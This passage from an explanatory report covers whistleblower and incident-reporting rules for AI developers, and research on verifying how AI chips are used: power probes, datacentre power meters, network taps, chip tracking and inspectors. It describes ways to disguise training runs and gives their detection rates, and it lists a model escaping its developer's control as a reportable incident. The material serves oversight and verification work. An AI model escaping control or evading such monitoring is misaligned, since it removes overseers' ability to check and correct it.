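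The protection is narrow and doesn't cover a technician at a company that only rents out chips, or an employee who goes to a newspaper. If the federal government were behind the seizure, a report to a federal authority might reach the people responsible. The state attorney general would be more independent. A general California law also protects employees who report suspected crimes to the authorities, and a 2002 federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders.

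The California act also requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. These incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, but not a change in who controls the company or a decision to use its chips for something else.

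In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of its AI Act. Unlike the California act, those rules can protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. They don't override national laws on classified information.

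### Research on checking how chips are used

Many verification proposals come from research on international agreements, under which one country would want proof that another wasn't training forbidden models. The same methods could help detect a seizure, but most are still designs or early experiments.

| Method | Evidence by late 2026 | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Power probe on a chip | Measurements on one Nvidia H200 | Whether the chip is training a model |
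| Power meter for a whole site | Computer simulation | Whether a large training run is under way |
| Network taps | Detailed design | Whether the data leaving a site match its declared work |
| Chip registry or location checks | Proposals, including a bill in Congress | Where the chips are |
| On-site inspectors and cameras | Proposals based partly on nuclear inspections | Physical changes and activity at the site |

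For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training. After being trained on other disguises, the software caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time and the hardest one 48 to 88 percent of the time. An added rule raised the detection rate for that disguise to at least 98 percent.

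Monitoring this way requires physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. A meter on the whole facility's power supply would be less intrusive. In a typical large training run, the chips all calculate and then exchange data, repeating this cycle about once a second. Their combined power use rises and falls with each cycle, while power use during inference is less regular.

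In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether software could find this rhythm in simulated power readings. The rhythm's speed drifts during a real run, so they used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, about 1,800 times as many as a meter that records every 15 minutes.

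The most effective disguise hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but after a full day the method detected 87 percent of those runs. In a small real experiment, that disguise required 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model. The method hasn't yet been tested on data from a real facility, and it could misclassify other regular work as training. Batteries that smooth a site's power demand could also hide the rhythm unless the verifier placed a meter closer to the chips.

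Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reports that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much work could be hidden, because the energy needed for each operation varies. The limit becomes much tighter if an inspector can also rerun the declared work under known conditions.

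Network taps would record evidence of everything that entered or left a data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that computes a short code, called a hash, from each piece of data. The auditor would keep only the hashes, which don't reveal the data. Later, the auditor could ask for some of the original data to go to a secure facility, which would check that they matched the hashes and the operator's account of its work. If a fraction *p* of the records were false, checking *k* random ones would find at least one with probability:

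1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The researchers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of undeclared work out of the data center unnoticed, but it wouldn't stop someone from doing that work inside.

Tracking the chips themselves is closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported advanced chips, such as inspections or signals from the chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff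 had privately told him the company could meet them.

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense legislation, but it wasn't yet law. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them, so it would leave out chips that stay in the United States. A location check also wouldn't reveal a seizure that left the chips in place.

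Inspectors on site could notice more. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include inspectors, seven a registry of chip locations and five whistleblower protections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding cameras that reveal tampering, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers joint monitoring of data center entrances highly feasible within two years.

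Inspectors who answered only to the government seizing the site would add little protection. International inspectors would be harder to silence, and expelling them would itself be a warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which countries would accept continuous checks at their declared chip clusters. If inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to turn the chips off.
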